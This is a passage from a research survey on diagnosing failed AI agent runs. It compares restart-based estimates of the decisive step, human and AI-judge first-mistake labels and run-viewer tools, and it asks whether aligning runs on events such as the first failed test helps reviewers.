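In a failed run, the drops always add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Step 3 is decisive here because it has the largest drop. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if one step accounts for at least half of the total drop, and *erosion* otherwise. Of the 47 failed runs they measured, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion, in which the decisive step has only the largest of several drops.

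To restart an agent partway through a run, the researchers repeated its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software and checked that the outputs and files matched. They then gave the agent the recorded conversation and let it continue. They restarted the agent eight times at regular points along the run, searched between the points where the chance fell most, and aimed for 32 restarts on each side of the largest drop they found. The 47 runs took 15,576 restarts, an average of 331 per run.

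The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. The agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. The researchers measured failed runs only from the 21 tasks that it had solved between two and six times, because the chance of success can't drop during a run if the agent always fails the task.

The decisive step is still an estimate, even with this many restarts. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their procedure on the measured runs, it picked the same step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. Their *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they could be confident that the chance of success stayed below 15%, is more stable. It typically came six steps after the decisive step.

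The agent also had a limit of 100 steps, so a restart late in a run had few steps left in which to succeed. When the researchers remeasured ten runs and gave every restart the full 100 steps, the decisive step moved later in four of them. A late decisive step can therefore mean that the agent was running out of steps, even if it had done nothing wrong.

### First mistakes marked by people

Reading a run takes much less work than restarting it hundreds of times. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked at a command line or analyzed biological data. They selected 1,423 of these for Traverse, a public benchmark that tests whether AI judges can find the first mistake.

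The study counts an agent's action as a mistake only if the agent commits to a decision instead of just reading something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads the task away from any path that could solve it. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third resolved disagreements.

An agent can make a mistake and still solve the task, and it can fail without any single step that annotators can mark. The published figures give this breakdown:

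| Outcome | Runs with a first mistake | Runs without one |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 343 | 808 |
| Failed | 779 | 588 |

Aligning on the first error would keep only 1,122 runs. It would remove 43% of the failures, those in which the agent went wrong gradually. The display would still include 343 successful runs, so a reviewer could compare agents that recovered with agents that did not.

Agents recovered from their first mistake in 30.5% of the runs that had one. An AI judge that read the agents' later reasoning judged that in 38.5% of these runs the agent never noticed the mistake. Recovery was much more common in software engineering (72%) than in command-line tasks (19%). Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since tests can show whether a fix worked.

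The annotators agreed fairly well on where the first error was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two annotators would pick the same step 5% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.73 means they agreed about 74% of the time.

Some of this agreement may have come from the AI judges' suggestions shown on the annotation screen for the biology runs, although the instructions told annotators to check every step themselves. Agreement also shows only that annotators found the same step convincing as the first error, and the agent might still have failed without that error.

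### The critical failure step

Some agents make many mistakes and recover from the early ones. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) address this in *AGENTRX*, which describes a set of 170 failed runs and a tool for diagnosing them. In 44 runs on web and file tasks, annotators marked 295 failures, almost seven per run. The annotators marked every failure and then chose the *critical failure step*, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover.

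In one of these runs, an earlier data set had marked a failure by a web-browsing agent. The coordinating agent recovered by switching to a file-opening agent, and the run became unrecoverable only after a later error about a nonexistent file. Aligning on the earlier failure would put a problem that had already been solved at the alignment point.

Barke and colleagues draw their runs much as Lifelines2 draws patient records before alignment. Each run is a horizontal line, with colored ticks for failures and a star for the critical step. Horizontal position shows the step number, so the stars are scattered across the chart. Lining up the stars would make it easier to compare what happened just before the critical step in each run.

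However, the annotators decided whether a failure was recoverable by reading one run, and an agent that failed to recover in that run might have recovered in another. In one run from Shen and colleagues' study, the agent's chance of success dropped most at step 14, but it still had some chance until the point of no return at step 91. A reader who knew only that the run had failed could easily conclude that the agent could not have recovered after step 14.

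Three annotators independently labeled 30 of the runs, and their average kappa was 0.89, which Barke and colleagues take as a sign that their failure categories are well defined. Labeling took an average of 20 to 24 minutes per run, depending on the type of task. At that rate, a reviewer with 200 failed runs would need about 70 hours to mark the alignment points before seeing an aligned display.

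### Mistakes defined by their correction

*CORRECT* (2025) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This step can differ from the one with the largest drop.

Suppose an agent never tests its work and solves 30% of its tasks. Its chance of success doesn't drop when it skips the tests, because the 30% already reflects that habit. But if it were made to run them, it might solve 80%. A developer trying to improve the agent would care more about the missing tests than about an unlucky choice elsewhere, but the prefix value would not reveal them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same limitation, because it also measures a step by letting the same agent try again.

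Whether correcting a step would rescue a run depends on what the correction can include. If step 1 can be replaced with writing the right fix immediately, correcting it would rescue almost any run. And when a run contains two errors that are each enough to cause failure, correcting only one does not help, so no single step meets the definition. *FALAT* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough, but a set of two or three steps gives a reviewer no single point to align on.

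Data sets can also leave much of the decision to their annotators. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which covers teams of agents, annotators pick the agent most responsible for the failure and then a mistake by that agent. The guidelines allow "some subjectivity", and the annotators vote on uncertain cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the *origin* of a failure, the earliest deviation that led to it, and does not expect this to match the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

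A reviewer who combines labels from several of these sources would therefore mix different alignment points. The event category needs to include both the definition of the first error and the annotator.

### AI judges as annotators

Labeling would cost much less if AI judges could reliably find the first mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models on Traverse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on failed software engineering runs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best result on failed command-line runs, at 32.3%.

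Many of the wrong answers were close. GPT-5.5 picked the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs but came within three steps in 48.7%. An error of three steps matters little to a reviewer looking at 30 steps on each side of the alignment point, but it matters more to one who wants to know what the agent did immediately before its first mistake.

The same researchers trained a much smaller model, Scout, on human labels and report that it finds the first mistake better than the large general models do. Scout can also choose the best of several attempts at a task, which raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of command-line tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing an attempt is easier than finding a mistake, because the model only has to separate good runs from bad ones. Because Scout learned from human labels, it will tend to mark the steps that people mark, whether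 or not those steps decided the outcome.

### Comparing the labels with the restarts

Shen and colleagues tested whether marked steps decided the outcome. They gave their 47 failed runs and the Traverse instructions to four OpenAI models acting as judges. The judges marked a mistake 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Position of the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
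| On the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

When the researchers could narrow the largest drop only to a short range of steps, they counted any label in that range as correct. Even so, only 4% of the labels counted as correct.

The researchers also restarted the agent immediately before and after 95 of the marked steps, at least 16 times on each side. The measured chance of success did not drop at 64 of these steps, and it dropped by 20 percentage points or more at only four. There were too few restarts to detect a small drop reliably, so some of the 64 steps may have lowered the chance of success by a few percentage points, but the judges clearly did not find many large drops.

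The definitions explain part of the mismatch. The Traverse instructions require a mistake to be a decision that changes something, but 81% of the decisive steps were reads, such as opening a file or searching for a word. The agent often misinterpreted what it had read. A judge could mark the reasoning that went with the read, but the mistake is easier to see later, when the agent states its diagnosis or edits the code.

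The judges also disagreed with one another. Among less similar judges, the pair that agreed most often gave the same answer on 21 of 57 runs (the 47 failures plus ten successes). The two newest judges agreed on 52, but they are closely related models and should not count as independent opinions. They also marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Some of these labels could be right, since an agent can recover from a mistake, but a human annotator marked a mistake in only one of the ten.

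That annotator had a background in software engineering and did not know how the runs had ended. The annotator read 30 failed runs and saw no mistake in seven of them. Of the other 23 labels, two were on the decisive step, three were before it and 18 were after it. Ten of those 18 came after the point of no return. The researchers measured the drop at ten of the marked steps and found none at five of them.

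The study had only one human annotator, so it cannot show how much people would differ. It does suggest that poor AI judgment is only part of the problem, because a careful person who rarely marked an error in a successful run still tended to mark the first error in failed runs too late.

The labels carry some information. For the best judges, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of the label, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. A reviewer could use such a label as a place to start reading, but it doesn't reliably mark where the run was lost.

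### Where the decisive step falls after alignment

Using the first symptom as the alignment point avoids disagreement between judges because software can find it by a fixed rule. Shen and colleagues use the first error message, failed test or failed script after the agent's first edit to the code. But a precise alignment point helps find causes only if the causes occur at about the same distance from it.

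Four runs from their study show how much the distance can vary. The agent was working on bugs in the Python libraries seaborn, scikit-learn and requests. The two seaborn runs are attempts at the same task.

| Run | First symptom | Decisive step | Position after alignment on the symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaborn, run 2 | Step 56 | Step 14 | 42 steps before the line |
| scikit-learn, run 3 | Step 27 | Step 19 | 8 steps before the line |
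| seaborn, run 5 | Step 30 | Step 62 | 32 steps after the line |
| requests, run 4 | None | Step 25 | Not displayed |

A reviewer who looked at the ten steps before the alignment line would see the decisive step only in the scikit-learn run. In the second seaborn run, the decisive step comes after the symptom. That agent had already lost most of its chance of success by step 62 and later reached the 100-step limit, so its decisive step is less informative than those in the other runs. The requests run disappears from the aligned view because the agent failed without any error message or failed test after its first edit.

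The decisive steps in the other runs are similarly scattered. Seven of the 47 runs have no symptom. In the remaining 40, the decisive step comes before the symptom 32 times and after it eight times. Its median position is 23 steps before the symptom, and the range runs from 91 steps before to 39 after. Only six of the 40 decisive steps fall within the ten steps before the symptom.

This scatter can hide a pattern that all the runs share. Suppose the agent searched the project's change history at the decisive step in all 40 runs. If the reviewer aligned the runs on that step, a temporal summary would show one bar with 40 searches. If the reviewer aligned them on the first symptom and used bars ten steps wide, the same searches would be spread over 12 bars. The tallest, covering 21 to 30 steps before the line, would contain 11. If agents also searched the change history at other times, even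 that low peak might be impossible to notice.

The reviewer might also find a false pattern. Just before a test fails, the agent has usually made an edit and run the test, so these steps would line up in almost every run, whatever had caused the agent to fail. A diagnosis recorded late can mislead in the same way.

Some of the distance comes from the rule that a symptom must follow the first edit. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before that edit, so it could not have come after the symptom. In one run on Django, a web framework, the largest drop coincided with an error message at step 11. The agent had not edited anything yet, so the first symptom under the rule came at step 20. But without the rule, many runs would align on an error the agent had caused deliberately to reproduce the bug.

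A human label gets closer to the decisive step than the first symptom does. In the study's per-run results, 19 of the failed runs have both a symptom and a mistake marked by the annotator. In nine of these runs, the decisive step is the marked step or one of the ten before it, compared with three for the first symptom. The sample is small, but it suggests that a label can be a better anchor than a symptom even when it rarely identifies the exact step. A reviewer would still need to look at steps well before the marked one.

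### Choosing an anchor for a question

The decisive step is closest to what a reviewer wants to find, the moment a run went wrong, but locating it is rarely practical. At 331 restarts per run, analyzing 200 failed runs would take about 66,000 restarts. Shen and colleagues also had to exclude about a quarter of the runs they tried to reconstruct, because the commands produced different output the second time. Reconstructing a run would be even harder if the agent had sent emails or changed a live database. An eroding run may also have no single moment when it went wrong.

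The first symptom is very easy to log, and it suits questions about recovery. If a reviewer aligns runs on the first failed test, the steps after it show whether the agent read the error, repeated the same command or changed its approach. The reviewer can compare these steps even if the cause occurred at a different point before the test in each run. Rahman and colleagues found that agents that noticed a mistake had usually done so only after an error message, so the symptom is often the agent's first reason to change course.

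The reviewer should still look separately at runs without a symptom. The final step looked correct in about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, so aligning on the end of the run would not reveal those failures either.

First-mistake labels fall between the two in effort. They can help a reviewer decide where to read, especially if two people have marked the same run. For a few important runs, the reviewer could restart the agent before and after the marked step to check whether it mattered. This would take far fewer restarts than measuring the whole run, though it would not find the decisive step if the label was wrong.

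Shen and colleagues' evidence against relying on labels comes from only two open-weight agents, both from the Qwen family, run on one set of software bugs in one simple framework. The weaker agent gave a similar result, with 14 of 217 labels falling on the decisive step in 60 failed runs. But agents that book travel or answer customers might fail in ways that are easier to see. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the first mistake, the decisive step and the first visible sign of failure could all be the same step.

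## Whether aligned runs help reviewers find what went wrong

No known study has had people review agent runs aligned on a single sentinel event, although the field is growing fast and one may exist. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with an evaluation of a tool that compares repeated runs of one task. Developers use the tool to find out why a team of agents succeeds in one run and fails in another.

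InconLens aligns the runs on milestones, the points where the agents have learned enough to move on, such as when they have found a share price. An AI model proposes milestones from the logs, and the developer edits, merges or deletes them. When the developer selects the stretch between two milestones, the tool shows one row per run, with colored blocks for each agent's actions. The rows resemble an aligned Lifelines2 display, except that their common reference point depends on the model's proposals and the developer's judgment.

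In the main example, a developer who had helped design the tool examined five runs in which the agents tried to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished the task. An AI-written summary of the errors showed that many runs had become stuck searching websites. The developer then compared the rows and saw that the less successful runs kept repeating similar searches, while the more successful ones switched to a script to fetch the data. The full logs revealed that the runs got stuck because websites had blocked the agents with a test meant to keep out automated visitors.

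The rows made the difference in strategy easy to see. But the developer already knew from the AI summary what to look for, and she had to read the logs to learn why the searches failed, so the example can't show how much the alignment helped.

Five other people with experience of such systems tried InconLens on the same runs, in sessions of about 70 minutes. They rated the workload as fairly low, and one recalled spending hours comparing logs line by line without the tool. But the instructions for each task told them which part of the screen to use. Yan and colleagues reported no completion times or accuracy scores, and nobody did the tasks without the aligned rows. The evaluation shows that people can follow such a display, but not that it helps them diagnose failures better.

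### Other run viewers and their evaluations

Many viewers show one run at a time. In *Agent Trajectory Explorer*, Desmond, Lee and colleagues (2025) present a run as a list of turns. They leave the comparison of runs to future work and report no evaluation. In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) draw a run as a graph, which they asked five researchers to rate. All five thought it more efficient than raw logs, but when rating whether they could interpret the graph without guessing, they gave scores ranging from 1 to 5 out of 5.

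SeaView compares whole experiments, such as the same agent before and after a change, by listing the tasks that only one version solved. In *SeaView*, Bula, Pujar and colleagues (2025) described two of the tool's views to ten researchers and developers and asked how long they usually needed to gather the same information. They said comparing two experiments took 10 to 30 minutes, but nobody measured how much of that time SeaView saves. Bula and colleagues also acknowledge that the side-by-side comparison of runs needs improvement.

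One evaluation, of Graphectory Viewer, did count correct answers. The tool combines many runs into a flow diagram that shows, for example, how many went from finding a bug to editing the code and then to checking the fix. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) asked five people to search sets of 25 runs for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They got 21 of 25 answers right with the viewer and 2 of 25 with a command-line tool. Everyone used the command-line tool first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A short script could also have found most of these features, and none of the tasks involved explaining why a run had failed.

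The designers of these four tools do not describe a menu like the one in Lifelines2 that would let a reviewer line up every run on its first failed test. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) combine runs by similarity instead. They argue that tool names and positions are not enough to match steps across runs, because agents repeat calls, skip steps and take different routes. Their program groups tool calls that have similar inputs, outputs and roles, then merges the runs into one graph. The graph can reveal a detour that only the low-scoring runs took, but it has no time axis, so a reviewer cannot see from it how long before a failure the detour began. They demonstrate the program on examples, without a user study.

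### Image checks in a neuroscience project

Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software for analyzing videos of fruit flies. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* includes a chart of their runs that is close to an unaligned Lifelines2 display. Each run has one horizontal bar, divided into the successive versions of the agent's solution and colored from dark for the worst version to bright for the best. Red ticks mark the steps at which the agent looked at an image, such as a video frame with its results drawn on top. The rows are ordered by the final version's score.

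The chart compares two tasks. In the first, the agents had to locate specific points on each fly's body and had a score to aim for. Every run with more than one version ended with a better solution than its first. In the second, the agents had to follow whole flies through the video without a score or any correct answers to check against. They looked at many images, but four of the eight runs with more than one version ended with a worse solution than their first. A reader can see this contrast without alignment, because the colors show whether each bar improves from left to right.

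Alignment would help answer the narrower question of whether looking at an image leads to a better next version. In the published chart, a reader has to find each tick and compare the colors on either side of it. If the runs were aligned on every image check, the version before the check would always be to the left of the alignment line and the next version to the right.

An agent often looks at several images in a row to answer one question, so Horstmann and colleagues grouped such looks into episodes. An aligned display should do the same to avoid showing needless copies of a run.

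An aligned chart would not explain why an image check failed to help. Horstmann and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and code changes to find out. In some episodes the agent did not recognize a real fault shown in the image, and in others it noticed the fault but dismissed it as harmless. Both would appear on the chart as an image check followed by no improvement, although a developer might fix the first with better image recognition and the second with different instructions.

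### Review questions that resemble the 2008 tasks

The 2008 experiment on graduate student records gives some idea of which review questions would benefit from alignment.

| Question about agent runs | Closest question in 2008 | Result with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents ran a test within ten steps of their first edit? | How many students submitted a paper within a month after their proposal? (20 records) | Much faster |
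| What usually happens just before agents ask for access? | What happened most often within a month of a student's first paper? | Much faster |
| How many agents ran at least three tests between their first edit and submitting their work? | How many students published at least three papers between proposal and defense? | No significant difference |
| Why did this run fail? | None | Not tested |

The question about access requests is the most promising. It includes the event to align on, and the requests can come at very different points from run to run, so reviewers would probably answer it faster with alignment, provided the event categories are reliable. "Just before" could mean one step or ten, so a reviewer should set the window before looking at the runs.

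The question "Why did this run fail?" doesn't specify which event to align the runs on, and the cause may not be an event. For example, an agent that opens the right file and misunderstands it leaves the same "file read" mark as one that understands it. Aligning many failed runs could show what they have in common, but the reviewer would still have to read some of them to judge whether the shared feature mattered.

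### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Suppose a reviewer aligns ten failed runs of one task on the first failed test in each. In eight of them, the agent edited a configuration file in the ten steps before the test failed, so the edit looks like the cause.

The same task also has ten successful runs, in which the agents recovered from a failed test. The reviewer aligns these the same way and finds the edit in seven.

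| | Edited the configuration file | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 8 | 2 |
| Successful runs | 7 | 3 |

The reviewer can now learn almost nothing from the edit, because the 15 runs that contain it are split almost evenly between the two groups, eight and seven. Editing this file is probably a normal part of the task.

If only two of the successful runs had contained the edit, the suspicion would be much stronger. A difference of eight to two or larger, in either direction, would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But a reviewer who looks through 30 equally common and unrelated event categories has about an even chance of finding at least one difference that large by luck, so the reviewer should check the pattern on new runs. A developer can also test it more directly than most doctors could, by preventing the edit in some new runs and seeing whether more of them succeed.

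The invented numbers resemble a real result. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,500 runs on software bugs and compared failed and successful runs on the same tasks. The agent's choice of files did not separate the two groups well. The function it changed within a file and the way it finished its work were more informative. A reviewer who used "file edited" as an event category would miss differences in which function the agent changed, however well the runs were aligned.

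Comparing runs of the same task matters because some tasks are harder than others. Repeated searching was the most stable warning sign that Shu and colleagues found, but they treat such signs mainly as clues that a task is hard. If most failures came from hard tasks and most successes from easy ones, agents would search more in the failed runs even if searching did no harm.

### An anchor for runs without an error

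Many successful runs have no failed test, so aligning on a failed test would drop them. The simplest solution is to align on a broader event that successful and failed runs share, such as the first test after an edit, whether it passes or fails. The test should come after an edit because an agent may run one earlier to reproduce the bug. Graphectory Viewer similarly labels a test before an edit as part of finding the bug and a test after an edit as a check on the fix.

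Some tasks have a natural milestone. Shu and colleagues record when an agent first reaches a file that the correct fix changes. A reviewer could align the runs on that step and compare what successful and failing agents did next.

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another field. It covers 5,000 runs in which agents investigated faults in online systems made up of many small services. In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty service at steps 37 to 40 but did not inspect its performance measurements. It then went back to the service where the symptoms had appeared and blamed it instead. If reviewers aligned runs on the first query about the faulty service, they could see how often successful agents looked at the measurements next.

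Agents that never reach the milestone would be missing from this display, and failing to reach it may be why their runs failed, so the reviewer needs to count them separately. Someone also has to know the correct answer to define the milestone. Without a reference fix, Shu and colleagues' method can infer the relevant files partly from edits that remain at the end of the run, but in a failed run those edits may be in the wrong files.

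If no shared event is suitable, the reviewer can add an artificial one, like the "comparison date" for untreated patients. In the Matplotlib run described earlier, the first symptom came eight steps after the first edit. If a successful run of the same task had its first edit at step 12, the reviewer would put a "comparison step" at step 20, as long as the agent was still working and had shown no symptom by then.

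The halfway point of each run would be a poor substitute because it depends on what happens later. An agent that gets stuck and reaches a 100-step limit has its halfway point at step 50, when it may already have been stuck for a long time. An agent that succeeds in 30 steps has its halfway point at step 15, when it may have only just started editing.

### What alignment could save

Alignment reduces the time it takes to find the relevant part of each run, but that may be a small part of a review. In interviews for *Atlas* (2026), by Suh, Zhang and colleagues, people who used agents for research said that making sense of a run's output typically took from half an hour to more than two hours. Suppose a reviewer needs a minute to find the first denied request in a run and ten minutes to read the text around it. If alignment cuts the search to ten seconds, the review takes about 8% less time.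 If the question needs only a five-second look at the event marks, the same cut makes the review 77% shorter. Alignment is therefore much more useful for counting and comparing events than for close reading.

Seeing many runs together can also reveal shared habits. If several agents keep searching a blocked website, for example, that suggests a weakness in the system, whereas a single agent might have been unlucky. Lu and colleagues used recurring mistakes in their 5,000 runs to design checks on the agents' reasoning, which raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in later tests. They found the mistakes without an aligned display, so the result supports comparing many runs but not any particular way of displaying them.

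A reviewer can also change the anchor quickly. If the steps before a failed test are uninformative, the reviewer can align the runs on the first edit or the first access request instead, as the hospital analysts did with admissions and drug doses. But each new anchor is another chance to find a meaningless pattern. Keeping a list of the anchors tried, including those that revealed no pattern, would help others judge how surprising the final pattern is.

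### Objections to aligning runs

A hospital event might be a few words in a database, while a single step in an agent run can contain pages of text. Across the 3,973 runs that Jyu and colleagues processed, the average log had 35,664 lines and about three million characters. Their graphs reduced each run to about 35 points on average, with the original text one click away, so even long logs can have a readable overview. But the overview may hide the important information. Most of the decisive steps in Shen and colleagues' study were ordinary reads and searches, which would look the same there as hundreds of harmless ones.

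Runs of different tasks are also hard to compare. A failed test in a charting library and a rejected payment on a travel site may have nothing in common except the label "error". Yan and colleagues warn that their method works best when a task has a fairly well-defined path. If runs differ widely, broad milestones miss important details and narrow ones occur in too few runs. A reviewer can avoid this by asking only about events that mean the same thing in every task, such as what agents do after a person denies a request. Comparing runs of one task is better for finding the cause of a failure. If a user gave the agent the task only once, a developer may be able to rerun it several times, though not if the agent sent real payments or emails.

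Unreliable anchors are a more serious problem. Huo and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step but shows no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in an endless loop. Aligning runs on the loop would leave such misunderstandings at different distances from the line, much like the decisive steps in the previous section. Looking at a longer stretch before the line helps only if the reviewer can recognize the misunderstanding there. This problem matters less for questions about what happened *after* a logged event.

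The strongest objection to aligned displays is that they may be unnecessary, because an AI judge can read three million characters far faster than a person. A script can answer counting questions, such as how many agents ran a test after their first edit, without a judge.

Suh and colleagues reply that asking an agent for a summary or an explanation works well only when people know what they want to find out. Someone returning to a long run may not know which decisions deserve attention. Their program, Atlas, draws a tree of the options an agent chose and rejected. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and another in a standard chat workspace, with the full transcript available both times. They reported that they understood the agent's decisions better and had a lower workload with Atlas. This suggests that a picture can help reviewers in ways a chat alone does not, but the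 participants rated their own understanding and workload, and Atlas showed them only one run at a time.

AI judges also make mistakes, and their labels rarely fell on the decisive step, as the previous section showed. An aligned display lets a person quickly check some of what the judges report. If a judge reports that agents usually delete a file just before asking for access, the reviewer can align the runs on the request and see how often a deletion comes just before it. The portfolio example worked in much this way. The AI summary suggested a pattern, the rows supported it, and the reason for it was in the logs.

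A fair test of alignment would give every reviewer the same AI summary and searchable logs, but show the aligned rows to only half of them. If the researchers planted a known fault in some of the runs, they could count how many reviewers in each group found it and how many blamed something harmless.
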